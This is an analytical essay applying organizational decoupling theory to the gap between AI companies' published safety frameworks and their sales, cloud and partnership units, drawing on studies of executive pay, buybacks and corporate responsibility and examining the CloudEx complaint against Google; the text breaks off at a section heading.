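# Decoupling between AI companies' safety policies and their commercial divisions

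## What does it mean to say that a safety policy is decoupled from practice?

Twenty AI companies have signed the safety commitments of the May 2024 Seoul summit, which include publishing a framework for managing the most serious risks of their models. Eight of the twenty had not published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

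Organization theorists use the term decoupling for a lasting gap between a formal policy and what an organization does or achieves. Its units may carry on as before, or they may follow the policy but come no nearer to its aim. Anyone can check whether a policy document exists, but it is harder to tell whether an existing policy is decoupled from practice. At an AI developer, research, safety and policy staff write the commitments, while other departments sell the models to governments, through cloud platforms and through partners. The staff who wrote a rule may follow it exactly even if it never appears in a sales contract.

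### Meyer and Rowan's argument

The idea took its standard form in sociology. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguish an organization's formal structure (its departments, positions, stated goals and policies) from what its members do day to day. Researchers had kept finding organizations in which people broke the rules, nobody implemented the decisions, and inspection was too vague to control anything. These findings did not fit the prevailing theory, descended from Max Weber, that formal structure exists because it is the best way to coordinate complicated work. Something else must explain why organizations build so much of it.

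Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations adopt certain structures because law, public opinion, the professions and the courts' notions of prudence define them as signs of a responsible organization. They call such shared beliefs myths, meaning that people take them for granted without checking whether they work, though a myth may be true. One of their examples is a No Smoking sign, which protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Companies employ economists for a similar reason. Perhaps nobody reads or believes the economists' analyses, but they reassure investors and help managers show after a failure that they had been prudent.

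Ceremonial adoption means adopting a policy mainly to look legitimate to outsiders. An organization that looks legitimate borrows more easily, attracts donations and investment, and faces fewer questions about its conduct. One that lacks the expected structures looks negligent to insurers, courts and its own staff. Legitimacy therefore improves an organization's chances of survival even if the adopted practice does no good.

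In daily work, ceremonial activities use resources without improving efficiency. General rules also fit particular situations badly, and different outsiders make incompatible demands. A bus company has to serve its required routes even when few people ride, and a safety inspector may delay a job intolerably. Meyer and Rowan consider four responses and find all of them inadequate. An organization can refuse the outsiders' demands, but it then loses the resources that come with legitimacy. It can conform rigidly and cut itself off from the outside world, but its members and backers will eventually notice that it cannot manage its external dealings. It can admit that its structure does not suit its work, but this destroys the legitimacy it wanted. Or it can promise reform, but this concedes that its present structure is not valid.

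On Meyer and Rowan's account, organizations separate their formal structure from their daily work, keeping the structure in place while the work varies with practical need. Managers delegate to professionals and avoid interfering. Goals become vague, data on results disappear, and inspection becomes a ritual. Organizations rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which people inside and outside the organization assume that everyone is doing the job properly and overlook what does not fit. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments do the same, accepting credentials at face value because this keeps their relationship with the organization more stable than close inspection would.

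Meyer and Rowan's recurring example is schools. *Educational Organizations as Loosely-Coupled Systems* (2023), an essay on the website of the education historian David Labaree, describes their "Schooling Rule", which defines education entirely by labels: the teacher is certified, the topic belongs to the standard curriculum, the student is registered, and the school is accredited. One can check all four labels without finding out whether the student learned anything. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) retells the example from the principal's side. A principal may introduce a formal scheme to improve teaching, but is generally not in the room to see whether teachers follow it. Schools also play down measures of achievement. "Schools produce students, not learning," Meyer and Rowan write. A high-school graduate is harder to discredit than a car, which buyers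 and governments can inspect and reject.

### Ceremony without fraud

Decoupling does not require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence that sustains a decoupled organization is "in no way fraudulent". Staff who publicly support the structure also commit to making things work behind the scenes, often through informal arrangements that the official rules would not allow. Meyer and Rowan decline to say whether loosely coupled organizations serve society worse than tightly run ones.

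Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, take the original definition of decoupling to mean a deliberate disconnect, and they add that an organization which decouples must avoid close inspection or be exposed as a fraud. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that when parts of a company responded to outside pressure locally, without coordination across the firm, the response could be intentional or could emerge without being planned. A gap between policy and practice at an AI company therefore does not by itself show an intention to deceive, since the same gap can appear whether a salesperson ignores the safety framework or has never read it.

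A symbolic policy can also come to govern practice, a process called recoupling. Boxenbaum and Jonsson attribute it partly to people hired into symbolic posts, most of whom refuse to see themselves as figureheads and try to do the job. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI governance inside companies, gives a similar role to employees who act on symbolic changes in company values. Outside criticism can help too. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, offer tentative evidence that firms in international project finance persuaded themselves, through their own statements, to carry out a standard that critics said they had adopted only on paper.

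### How well AI safety fits the theory

Meyer and Rowan place organizations on a continuum. Firms at one end make goods that customers can easily evaluate. Their success depends on efficiency, so they monitor work closely. Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling at the other end, among organizations whose methods vary and whose output is hard to evaluate. Their examples are schools, government bureaucracies, and research and development units.

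Much of AI safety belongs at the same end of the range as schools, where results are hard to measure. A safety policy succeeds when harm does not happen, and the gravest harms in question have never happened anywhere, so nobody can count the successes. Ali and colleagues found a milder version of this problem among ethics staff at technology companies, who struggled to prove or quantify the results of their work in firms that reward what they can measure. Outside scrutiny is also thin. The schools Meyer and Rowan described had accrediting agencies, though lenient ones. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), there is no forum where the leading AI laboratories must justify their safety decisions, and they revise their commitments unilaterally.

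This account fits less well when a commitment concerns plain facts, such as whether the company ran the required test before the release date, whether the contract includes the usage policy, or whether the misuse filter is running on the copy of the model that a government agency uses. These questions have yes-or-no answers, and the obstacle to getting them is access rather than ambiguity. AI companies are also trusted less readily than school districts. Haack and colleagues point out that demands for inspection are particularly strong in corporate responsibility, where campaigners publicly name and shame companies, and they doubt that decoupling can last long under such scrutiny.

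Customers judge an AI company's commercial products by results. They try a model, compare its price and performance with a rival's, and leave if they are not satisfied. The same company's safety function depends largely on confidence. Meyer and Rowan's formal proposition that elements of structure become decoupled from activities "and from each other" covers this situation, though commentators usually quote it for something else. A safety department and a sales department can each work conscientiously by its own rules for years without having to confront the other, as long as nobody tries to integrate them.

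### What AI companies publish, and who writes it

AI companies publish four kinds of commitment, and the four bind different things.

Principles are the broadest kind of safety policy. They state a company's general values, sometimes list uses it will not pursue, and have the backing of senior executives. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the company's AI Principles in 2018, and OpenAI published its Charter the same year. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, notes that fairness, safety, accountability, privacy and transparency recur in nearly all such principles, across institutions and countries. On Meyer and Rowan's theory, documents written for outsiders' approval would look this similar, although people who had thought hard about the subject might also arrive at the same list.

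A safety framework is narrower and far more technical. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are the best known, and the bibliography of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists others from Amazon, Cohere, NAVER and G42. Safety researchers and policy staff do most of the drafting, and the company's leadership approves the text. The Seoul commitments give the general pattern. A company agrees to assess the risks of its most capable models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what it will do when a model reaches them. In the extreme case, it agrees "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". These commitments apply to a model at certain stages, such as before training or release, and have little to do with the customer.

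A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model and reserves the company's right to cut off those who do it anyway. Legal, policy and trust-and-safety staff (who handle product abuse) write it. The company's promise to the public that it will enforce the policy is mostly implicit. Commercial staff deal with this document more than with the other three because it is part of the sales contract.

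The last kind is the specification of model behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution that Anthropic writes for its Claude models. Its writers are mainly researchers who shape how the models should behave, and they describe what a model should refuse and whose instructions should prevail when instructions conflict. A specification states an aim that training does not reliably achieve, so a model may depart from it because of a technical failure, without any gap between policy and practice within the company.

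A single sale can fall under all four documents or only one or two, depending on their wording and how the customer gets the model.

### The units that sell

Commercial units are the parts of a company that sell or deliver its models. A government sales team competes for public contracts and negotiates their terms. A cloud division rents out models, often including other developers' models, along with computing power and storage. A partnerships team arranges for other firms to build the company's models into their products.

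Companies judge their commercial divisions by financial results. Business software salespeople commonly have quotas and earn commission on the contracts they sign, and the heads of their divisions are responsible for revenue and profit. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, report their cloud segments' revenue and operating income to investors every quarter, but no comparable figure exists for harm avoided.

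Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology and consulting firms. The ethics workers' colleagues were friendly, and many said they wanted to help. But power in these companies centred on product launches, and an ethics measure that might delay a launch risked making no progress. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships the ethics workers relied on. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* likewise describes ethics staff with unclear mandates in companies whose performance metrics leave ethics out. Both works concern product teams, and the smallest firm in the interview study had about 6,000 employees, so they apply to the sales staff of a young AI developer only by analogy. The analogy seems fair, since sales quotas are at least as firm as launch dates.

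### Two forms of decoupling

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that scholars had been using "decoupling" for two different failures. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out, as when a manufacturer announces a plan to cut carbon emissions and runs its plants as before. In means–ends decoupling, the organization carries out the policy, but the policy does little to achieve its stated purpose. Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues (2024), in *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, give the example of Nestlé, which made a substantive effort to monitor and remedy child labour in its supply chain, including local training. Many years later, the effort had still not substantially reduced child labour on cocoa farms.

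The same two failures can occur at an AI developer. A company might sell a model without running the tests its safety framework requires, which is a gap between policy and practice. It might also run every test on schedule but still have a gap between means and ends, because the tests cannot detect the danger they are meant to detect.

Scholars differ in how they measure the "ends". Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, compare a practice with the organization's core goals, so a well-run recycling scheme counts as decoupled if it contributes little to the organization's main business. Athanasopoulou and colleagues compare a practice with the social or environmental goal it was supposed to serve. Only the second comparison makes sense for safety commitments, because a framework that prevented a disaster would have achieved its stated purpose even if it earned the company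 nothing.

Athanasopoulou and colleagues report from earlier research that monitoring and transparency can reduce policy–practice decoupling, but means–ends decoupling is much harder to restrain. Bromley and Powell suspect that pressure for accountability contributes to it, because organizations build increasingly complex structures to evaluate work whose effects nobody can see clearly, constantly reform themselves, and divert resources from their core goals. Ali and colleagues therefore consider AI ethics a good candidate for means–ends decoupling. On the sales side, plain non-compliance deserves at least as much suspicion, because companies publish their safety frameworks but keep most of their contracts confidential, and outsiders can put little pressure on terms they can't see.

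## When do companies in other industries adopt policies without following them?

To measure decoupling, a researcher has to see both the policy and the practice, but companies usually publish only the policy. Early evidence therefore came mostly from close studies of single organizations. The management scholars James Westphal and Edward Zajac avoided this problem by studying the pay of American chief executives. Large companies used the proxy statement, the document they mail to shareholders before the annual meeting, both to announce new pay plans and to report what they had granted under each one.

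### Incentive plans that companies never used

These long-term incentive plans pay executives in shares or cash only if the company meets set performance goals over three to six years. Ordinary stock options have no such condition. Investors in the 1980s complained that executive pay depended too little on results, and companies could answer the complaint by adopting such a plan. Chief executives had reason to dislike the plans because they made their pay less certain.

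Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, followed 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades. A substantial number adopted a long-term incentive plan and then used it little or not at all, especially if they had a powerful chief executive or had been performing poorly. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans to tie pay to shareholders' interests, while later adopters seemed to want the legitimacy of having one. Both results fit Meyer and Rowan's account of ceremonial adoption. Once every respectable company has a plan, a company may adopt one without wanting to change how it pays people.

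Adopting a plan without using it makes sense only if outsiders reward the adoption. *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) tested whether they do, with data on 408 companies from 1982 to 1992. The companies adopted 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991 and made no grants under 102 of them, or 52 percent. Every company that made grants announced them together with the plan, and none of the others made any by the end of the period, so the unused plans were not just slow to start.

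The study then measured each company's excess return, which is the difference between its shares' actual return and the return expected given the market. Over the two days around the mailing of the proxy statement, excess returns averaged 1.85 percent for plans that companies used and 2.13 percent for plans they did not. The gain was still there a year later, at 1.59 percent for used plans and 1.96 percent for unused ones. After controlling for earlier pay arrangements and board control, the study found no difference in excess returns between the two groups.

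How a company explained its plan made more difference to its stock return than whether it used the plan. About half the proxy statements explained the new plan as a way to align executives' interests with shareholders'. When companies did not use their plans, the two-day return averaged 2.83 percent with this explanation and 1.37 percent without it. Other explanations, such as the need to keep talented managers, brought no significant gain.

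The data do not prove that the companies fooled their investors. A shareholder who read in 1987 that a company had a new plan but had made no grants yet could reasonably expect grants to follow. Westphal and Zajac also point out that investors guess how other investors will react, and the usual reaction to such plans had been favorable, so even an investor who doubted the plan could have bought the shares.

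Unused plans also made board reform less likely, which bears more directly on safety policy. Shareholder groups at the time wanted companies to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair and to appoint more directors from outside the company. Companies that had adopted a plan in the previous three years were less likely to make either change, whether or not they had used the plan. The main statistical model implies that an unused plan cut the odds of separating the two jobs in a given year by more than half, and cut them to about a seventh if the company had also used the language of shareholder alignment. Large institutional investors pressed for board reform, but an unused plan weakened the effect of their pressure. Share prices rose after symbolic adoption even at companies where these investors held a lot of stock.

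A policy that nobody follows can still make a more intrusive reform look unnecessary. By analogy, a published safety framework might reduce demand for outside inspection of an AI developer even if its sales staff had never read it.

### Share buybacks and the company a company keeps

Westphal and Zajac studied share buybacks in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001) to find out which companies decouple. In a buyback program, the board approves a written plan to repurchase a certain number of the company's shares. Investors generally welcome the announcement, partly because managers can't spend money returned to shareholders on expanding the company for their own benefit. The plan sets no date for the purchases, so a company can announce a program and buy nothing.

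The sample covered 412 large and medium-sized companies from 1985 to 1991. They adopted 544 share buyback programs between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the preceding five years. Over the five years after adoption, companies bought on average 9 percent a year of the shares they could have bought under the plan. The total was higher over a longer period, since companies had bought on average about 43 percent of the shares authorized under their earlier programs.

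Several things predicted how much a company would buy, including the chief executive's power. Companies with more powerful chief executives tended to buy less. The measure of power combined four facts: how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, what share of the board had joined since the chief executive took office, whether the same person chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. The study's proposed explanation is that a chief executive would rather keep the cash, and that an independent board is more likely to insist on spending it as announced.

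Companies also bought back fewer shares when their directors sat on the boards of firms that had announced buybacks and quietly left them unfinished. A director who has seen another board do this knows that it can be done. Companies linked to such firms only indirectly, through the board of a bank or other financial institution, also bought back fewer shares. Companies were less likely to complete their buybacks, too, if they had left their own incentive plans unused or had ties to firms that had done so.

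The effects of these factors are fairly small, though Westphal and Zajac describe them as strong predictors. In the main model, a chief executive about one standard deviation more powerful than average lowered yearly purchases by about 0.4 percentage points, from an average of 9. Connections had a larger effect. A company whose connected firms had bought nothing would buy about 2 percentage points less per year than one whose connected firms had bought back everything they announced, and about 3.5 points less if it also had a chief executive of above-average power. Effects of this size are visible across hundreds of companies but would be very hard to see among the handful of firms that build the most capable AI models.

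A more basic worry about the measure is that a buyback program authorizes purchases without strictly promising them, and a company may hold back because its share price has risen or because it needs the money for something else. The study controlled for cash flow, debt, size and performance. It also argues that surprises such as a price war or a lawsuit should have nothing to do with who sits on the board, and so could not produce the pattern it found. That seems right for surprises but is less convincing for the connections between boards, because companies with a relaxed attitude to their own announcements may choose the same sort of directors, who would then reflect that attitude rather than cause it.

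Companies with more institutional shareholders carried out, if anything, less of their programs. Westphal and Zajac suggest that institutions with large holdings may be easier to satisfy with symbolic policies, because they find it hard to sell their shares and are attached to the formal signs of good governance.

### Evasion and muddling through

All three studies infer motive from statistics, and nobody asked the executives why the plans went unused. In each case, the person who stood to lose from the policy was also best placed to stall it. Most company policies differ in this respect. A rule on factory safety or customer screening affects thousands of people, none of whom has the chief executive's power or clear personal stake.

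Crilly and colleagues studied policies of this more ordinary kind, on corporate social responsibility. They compared 17 multinationals, all of which had adopted such policies, in groups of two or three from the same industry. They chose each group to include at least one company that carried out its policies and one that did so less fully. Judging by company documents, 169 interviews with executives and ratings from three agencies, seven companies carried out their policies consistently, five did so in part, and five hardly did. Because the researchers picked the companies for contrast, these numbers don't measure how common decoupling is.

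To measure how easily companies could hide poor practice, the researchers also interviewed 190 outsiders, including campaigners, regulators, unions and customer groups. In each industry, they compared the outsiders' ratings of companies with those of a rating agency that had better data. Outsiders rated banks and food companies too highly because they could not easily see how those companies behaved. Their ratings of chemical and high-technology companies were much closer to the agency's.

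Two combinations of circumstances were associated with decoupling. In the first, the company could conceal what it did, its managers disagreed about their responsibilities, and they saw the policy mainly as a way to reduce risk rather than as a source of business. This was true of a food company, an energy company and a mining company, and interviews suggested that all three had decoupled deliberately. Their social responsibility units were part of the communications or corporate relations departments. The mining company's head of compliance wanted colleagues to take safety and the environment more seriously, but "because the bottom line is strictly financial, those concerns are out of scope".

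In the second combination, outsiders disagreed among themselves about what the company ought to do, and so did its managers. Two high-technology companies and a chemicals company fell into this group. The researchers found little sign that headquarters meant to deceive anyone; local managers had filled the gaps in their own way. At one of the technology companies, a regional head dropped a joint project with an education ministry, saying it lacked local acceptance. At the other, a visitor to the company's factories in China thought headquarters did not know enough about conditions there. The chemicals company's head of social responsibility wanted a single standard everywhere, but the business units had substantial autonomy and the central department's main job was to write reports.

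An AI developer could resemble either group. Its contracts are easy to conceal, as the mining company's conduct was. But its safety staff may resemble the chemicals company's central department, which was responsible for the published account but had little say over what a regional sales office signed.

Companies whose managers agreed with each other followed their policies more consistently. Three did so even though outsiders were divided, apparently because their executives shared a view of what the company owed to society. Two more did so because they saw a business opportunity. When outsiders cannot tell good companies from bad ones, a company that wants their cooperation has a reason to prove itself. Self-interest can therefore lead a company to follow its policy, which the studies of pay and buybacks were unlikely to show.

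By Crilly and colleagues' measure, the two combinations account for only a little over half of the decoupling in the sample. At one mining or oil company, for instance, the executives all agreed on a narrow view of their duties, and the company did very little. The interviews took place over little more than a year, so they cannot establish causation. Executives also have reason to describe a deliberate gap as an accident, although the outsiders' accounts offer some check. Crilly and colleagues present muddling through as an addition to the strategic explanation, not a replacement for it.

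### What happens when a symbolic policy becomes real

A gap between policy and practice can close without senior leaders deciding to close it. In *From Ritual to Reality*, András Tilcsik (2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formal budgeting system under outside pressure. Senior officials disliked the system and kept allocating money by their own judgment. But to keep up appearances, they hired people who understood the system, and these people also believed in it. As the new staff grew in number and influence, the agency began to budget as its policy required.

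This is a single case, and the outcome depended on the new employees gaining authority over the budget. If they had only produced documents for outsiders, the old practice could presumably have continued for much longer. Similarly, hiring many safety specialists at an AI company would change little on the commercial side unless some of them gained a say in deals.

Recoupling can also be sudden and unpleasant. For *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school in the United States. The school had long professed accountability, but teachers ran their classrooms much as they liked. Then a new principal began to enforce accountability by inspecting classrooms and insisting on standard procedures. Teachers lost routines they had relied on, no longer knew what counted as good work, and called the result "turmoil". Eventually they organized against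 the principal.

People who resist a newly enforced rule are not necessarily acting in bad faith. The teachers at Hallett's school had built a workable way of teaching around a rule that nobody applied, and suddenly enforcing the rule destroyed it. Salespeople who have negotiated for years on the assumption that a safety policy is somebody else's concern could likewise resist a new approval step, and some of their complaints might be justified.

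### Transparency and what it leaves unsolved

Most of the companies in these studies could count on outsiders not looking closely. Bromley and Powell expect closer scrutiny to turn policy–practice decoupling into means–ends decoupling. Auditors and campaigners can see activities far more easily than results, so an organization they monitor produces training sessions, reports and completed assessments, whether or not these serve the goal.

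The interviews by Crilly and colleagues suggest that the shift is incomplete. All three companies that muddled through were in the two industries where outsiders were best informed. Outside scrutiny may discourage deliberate evasion, but it does not give a head office control over its business units.

*Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Frank Wijen, 2014) explains why closer checking might do harm, focusing on sustainability standards such as those for forestry or farming. Wijen calls a field opaque when outsiders have trouble observing what companies do, working out which practices cause which effects, and measuring the results. Standard-setters in such fields usually respond with clear, uniform rules, strong incentives to comply, and the spread of "best practices". These measures increase compliance, but they can also make the standard less effective at achieving its goal,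 because uniform rules suit some places badly and a company that earns its certificate by following the rules has no reason to check whether the forest is any healthier. Wijen proposes getting companies to adopt the goal as their own, encouraging them to think about the whole system, and fitting standards to particular settings. The paper is theoretical and does not measure the size of the trade-off.

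In a commentary titled *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, Patrick Haack and Dennis Schoeneborn (2015) objected that Wijen treats opacity and achievement as plain facts about a field. In institutional theory, people settle between them what counts as transparent or successful, so a researcher who declares that a standard has failed is taking a side. The objection has some force for AI safety, where companies and their critics disagree about how much risk is tolerable. But some outcomes don't depend on agreement, such as whether a forest is still standing or whether a model gives a user working instructions for a weapon. For these outcomes, Wijen's question of whether the rules achieve their purpose has an answer, though it may be hard to find.

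### Five predictions for AI companies

None of these studies were about AI developers, and pay plans, buybacks and social responsibility programs differ from safety commitments in many ways. Their findings still suggest some testable predictions about AI companies.

1. AI companies will keep commitments that outsiders can check more often than commitments they cannot check. Publishing a test report with a new model is easy to verify, while putting a usage restriction into a confidential contract is not. If leaked or released contracts turned out to carry the published restrictions as reliably as companies publish their reports, this prediction would be wrong.

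2. Companies that published a safety framework late, after governments and competitors had made one normal, will carry out less of it than early adopters. The comparison has to be between companies of similar size and with models of similar capability, since late adopters may just have fewer staff. Equally thorough testing by both groups would count against it.

3. Where the chief executive dominates the board, the company will more often set aside a commitment that stands in the way of an important launch or sale. Given how small this effect was for buybacks, one or two cases either way would prove little. A series of cases in which dominant chief executives gave up large contracts to keep a published rule would be strong evidence against it.

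4. Most gaps on the commercial side will be uneven, with one sales team or region applying a rule that another ignores, and without any instruction from the top. This is what muddling through looks like. Deliberate evasion should leave different traces, such as the same omission in every contract of a certain kind, or messages in which executives decide on it. If investigators mainly found traces of that sort, the more cynical explanation would be the better one.

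5. As laws and disclosure rules make safety work more visible, companies will skip fewer of the tests they have promised, but the tests will not become much better at detecting dangerous behavior before release. The prediction fails if companies under the strictest disclosure rules go on skipping tests. It also fails if, as compliance improves, users and outside researchers find fewer serious problems that the companies' own tests had missed.

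## How can an outsider tell a broken commitment from an exception or a gap in coverage?

Suppose a reporter finds that an army is using an AI model in a way the developer's published policy forbids. The company may have broken its own rule, but the rule may also never have covered that customer, a senior manager may have waived it, or the company may have dropped it a month earlier. These cases need different remedies, though critics tend to call them all hypocrisy. For example, stricter enforcement won't help if the rule doesn't cover anyone who buys through a reseller.

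### Six questions

An outsider can tell these situations apart by asking six questions. The order matters because nobody can say whether a company broke a rule without first knowing how the rule is worded and what it covers.

1. What was the wording of the policy on the day of the conduct? Companies often rewrite a policy on the same web page, so today's text may be the wrong one. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2023), a list of rules for customers, stayed in force until Google rewrote it in December 2024, so the older text governs anything a customer did in July 2024. Letters from the time can help to date a rule. In September 2024 EFF (2024), a digital rights group, reminded Google of its promise about surveillance, which confirms that the promise still stood.

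2. Did the policy apply to this channel and this customer? Rules can differ between products of the same company. In its 2026 acceptable use policy, Google Cloud forbids customers to assist in the unlawful use of weapons, but the clause covers only its mapping service. If the rule did not extend to the route by which the customer got the model, the finding is an *uncovered channel*.

3. What did the commercial unit do? The answer has to be an act or an omission, such as signing a contract without the usage policy or switching off a filter. If the rule applied and the unit acted against it without permission, the finding is an *ignored rule*, whether or not anyone meant to break it.

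4. Did anyone approve an exception, who was it, and did the company disclose it? A *granted exception* is a waiver for a particular customer or deal by someone with the authority to give one. A salesperson who waves the rule aside without that authority has ignored it. Disclosure does not decide whether the exception was valid, but outsiders who never hear of it will go on believing that the rule holds for everyone.

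5. Did the company change the rule before or after the conduct? A *revised rule* is one that the company has rewritten so that it permits what it used to forbid. If the change came first, the conduct was within the rules and any criticism belongs to the change itself. If the change came afterwards, the old rule still governs what happened under it.

6. If the unit followed the rule, did the rule serve its purpose? If it did not, the finding is an *ineffective rule*. A company might screen every customer as promised with a form that any customer can pass by ticking a box.

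More than one finding can apply in the same case. A company may ignore a rule and later revise it, or it may exempt one agency from a rule that was already doing little good. Sometimes a finding has to wait because nobody outside the company knows the facts it depends on.

If a company persistently ignores a rule, that is policy–practice decoupling. If the rule is ineffective, that is means–ends decoupling. The other three findings are harder to classify because the company's conduct is consistent with its rules as they stood, but they can still amount to decoupling. For example, a company that exempts all its largest customers has a policy with little connection to its business, even if the right person signed every exemption.

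### What each kind of evidence can establish

Contracts are the best evidence of coverage and exceptions because they contain the agreed terms, but they do not show what anyone did afterwards. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports on Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon have provided cloud services to Israel's government since 2021. The contract barred both companies from denying their services to particular government entities. This term could make it hard for Google to enforce a usage policy against an army unit, but it is not evidence that a unit violated one.

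Internal documents are better evidence of conduct because staff usually wrote them before anyone had accused the company of anything, so they had less reason to distort the facts. But the available documents may be incomplete. Someone who leaks ten emails may have lacked, or chosen to withhold, an eleventh in which a lawyer approved the deal.

A court filing establishes only what one side alleges until someone tests the claims. For example, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports a legal claim by an AI engineer that Google dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its work for the Israeli government. Google DeepMind disputes his account. Sworn testimony, documents that the other side had to hand over and a judge's findings deserve more weight than a filing.

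Anonymous employees can explain how a rule works in practice, which documents may not record. But readers can't judge how much such a person could see, or whether they have a grievance. It helps a great deal if they bring documents or a second person independently gives the same account. Former staff who stay silent may have no choice. Breese describes how the Google DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori helped force the company to reverse course on gagging people who had left.

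Company statements are most convincing when they hurt the company. A general denial is weak evidence, but a detailed one is often useful, partly because others can check the details and partly because of what the company admits in making it.

Outsiders also have to interpret silence, because companies do many things that they never publish. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports that the company reviewed more than 500 projects against its Principles that year, but it discusses few of the decisions. Frey (2020), in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI*, explained on behalf of Google Cloud that publishing every decision would conflict with its privacy commitments. An outsider would therefore expect to find no published review for a given customer, whether or not a review took place. Silence counts against a company only to the extent that it is more likely if the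 practice is missing than if the practice exists. That is the case when the company promised to publish something and did not, or when it answers an accusation without mentioning an approval that would have cleared it.

Even large shareholders can hardly claim more than a possible conflict with a company's principles when they have not seen how a contract works in practice. In a proposal quoted by Fortune (2026), investors seeking more oversight of Google's government contracts wrote that the Nimbus contract "may not align" with the company's data governance principles.

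### The CloudEx complaint

In August 2025 a former Google employee filed a confidential complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that Google had broken its own AI policies by helping an Israeli military contractor. The main public account is The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (February 2026). Its reporter had reviewed the complaint and the internal documents that came with it.

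According to those documents, Google's cloud division received a support request in July 2024 from someone with an Israel Defense Forces (IDF) email address. Gemini, Google's AI model, sometimes failed to analyze aerial video properly, and the customer wanted it to identify objects such as drones, armored vehicles and soldiers more reliably. The name on the request matches that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm that the former employee describes as an IDF contractor. Google staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. After several messages, the customer wrote that the problem had resolved itself. The request had also gone to a second Google employee, who allegedly worked on the IDF's cloud account.

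Google contests the allegations but does not dispute that it received the request and answered it. Its spokesperson told The Washington Post that this was a "general use question" of the kind Google answers for any customer, and that its staff had given only routine help-desk advice. The account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, which the spokesperson argued was too little for any meaningful use. The two sides disagree about how far the help went, and internal tests do sound like slightly more than routine advice.

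#### The wording in July 2024

Google's *AI Principles* at the time listed applications that the company would not "design or deploy". These included weapons and anything else mainly meant or used to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as surveillance technologies "violating internationally accepted norms". The promise about weapons was narrower than the Post's paraphrase that Google would not deploy AI "in relation to weapons" at all.

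Software that finds soldiers in drone footage can help aim a missile, but it can also help guard a base or track an army's own patrols. The reported request does not show which use the customer intended. Google had faced a similar question in 2018 over a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage. The Verge's *Google pledges not to develop AI weapons* described that project as hypothetically permitted under the new Principles because its purpose was non-offensive, but a Google representative called it too close for comfort. By that standard, someone at Google should have hesitated over the CloudEx request, but the request is not enough to show a breach.

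The surveillance promise is no easier to apply, because Google did not say which norms it meant. Armies routinely watch each other from the air, which is different from constantly monitoring civilians. The objects in the request were military, which fits reconnaissance at least as well as civilian monitoring.

#### Whether the promise reached the help desk

Google Cloud had adopted the same bans. *Google Cloud's Approach to Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaganovich, Kanungo and Hanssen, 2023) listed them among the things the division would not pursue, and an October 2024 edition (Kaganovich et al., 2024), published three months after the request, repeated them. The bans therefore covered the division, but it is less clear whether they extended to what customers did with a general product.

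"Design or deploy" might refer only to what Google itself builds or fits out for a customer. When Google applied the Principles to its cloud business in 2018, it added that it could not control all downstream uses of its technology. On this reading, the case would be mostly a gap in coverage, because only the usage policy limited customers, and the version then in force did not ban military use. That version did forbid "tracking or monitoring people without their consent", which taken literally could include soldiers filmed by a drone, but nothing public shows whether the policy was part of this customer's contract.

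On the alternative reading, the help matters more than the sale. Once Google's own staff test and advise on how to recognize soldiers in aerial video, they are taking part in the use, and the bans plausibly apply to them. If the footage served a forbidden purpose, Google would have ignored its own rule. This seems the more natural way to read a promise about what a company will do, but the conclusion then depends on what the footage was used for, which nobody has established.

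Google's review procedures may have missed the request on either reading. Frey described two kinds of review in Google Cloud, one for products and one for early-stage deals that involve custom work, and a support question about a finished product fits neither. According to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, any team could ask for advice, but a support worker would first have had to notice that a question about a software bug raised an ethical issue. A breach of this kind could happen without anyone deciding to evade the Principles, much like the muddling through that Crilly and colleagues found in other industries.

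#### Google's argument from size

Google's main defense is that the account was too small to matter, but the two bans contain no minimum size. The Principles list scale as one of four factors that Google would consider when evaluating likely uses. Another is whether Google supplies a general-purpose tool or a custom solution. Google's reply draws on both factors, but they belong to the part about weighing risks, and the bans are in a separate list of things the company would not do at all.

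A small bill can also buy a fair amount of video analysis. The Post points out that Google's separate video service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute. At that price, $200 would pay for about 1,333 more minutes, bringing the total to roughly 39 hours of footage a month. This is only a rough guide because the request concerned Gemini, which has its own prices. Spending at this level suggests a trial more than a system in daily military use, which supports Google's account to some extent, although a company can also refuse most easily during a trial.

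#### Exceptions, later changes and what remains unproved

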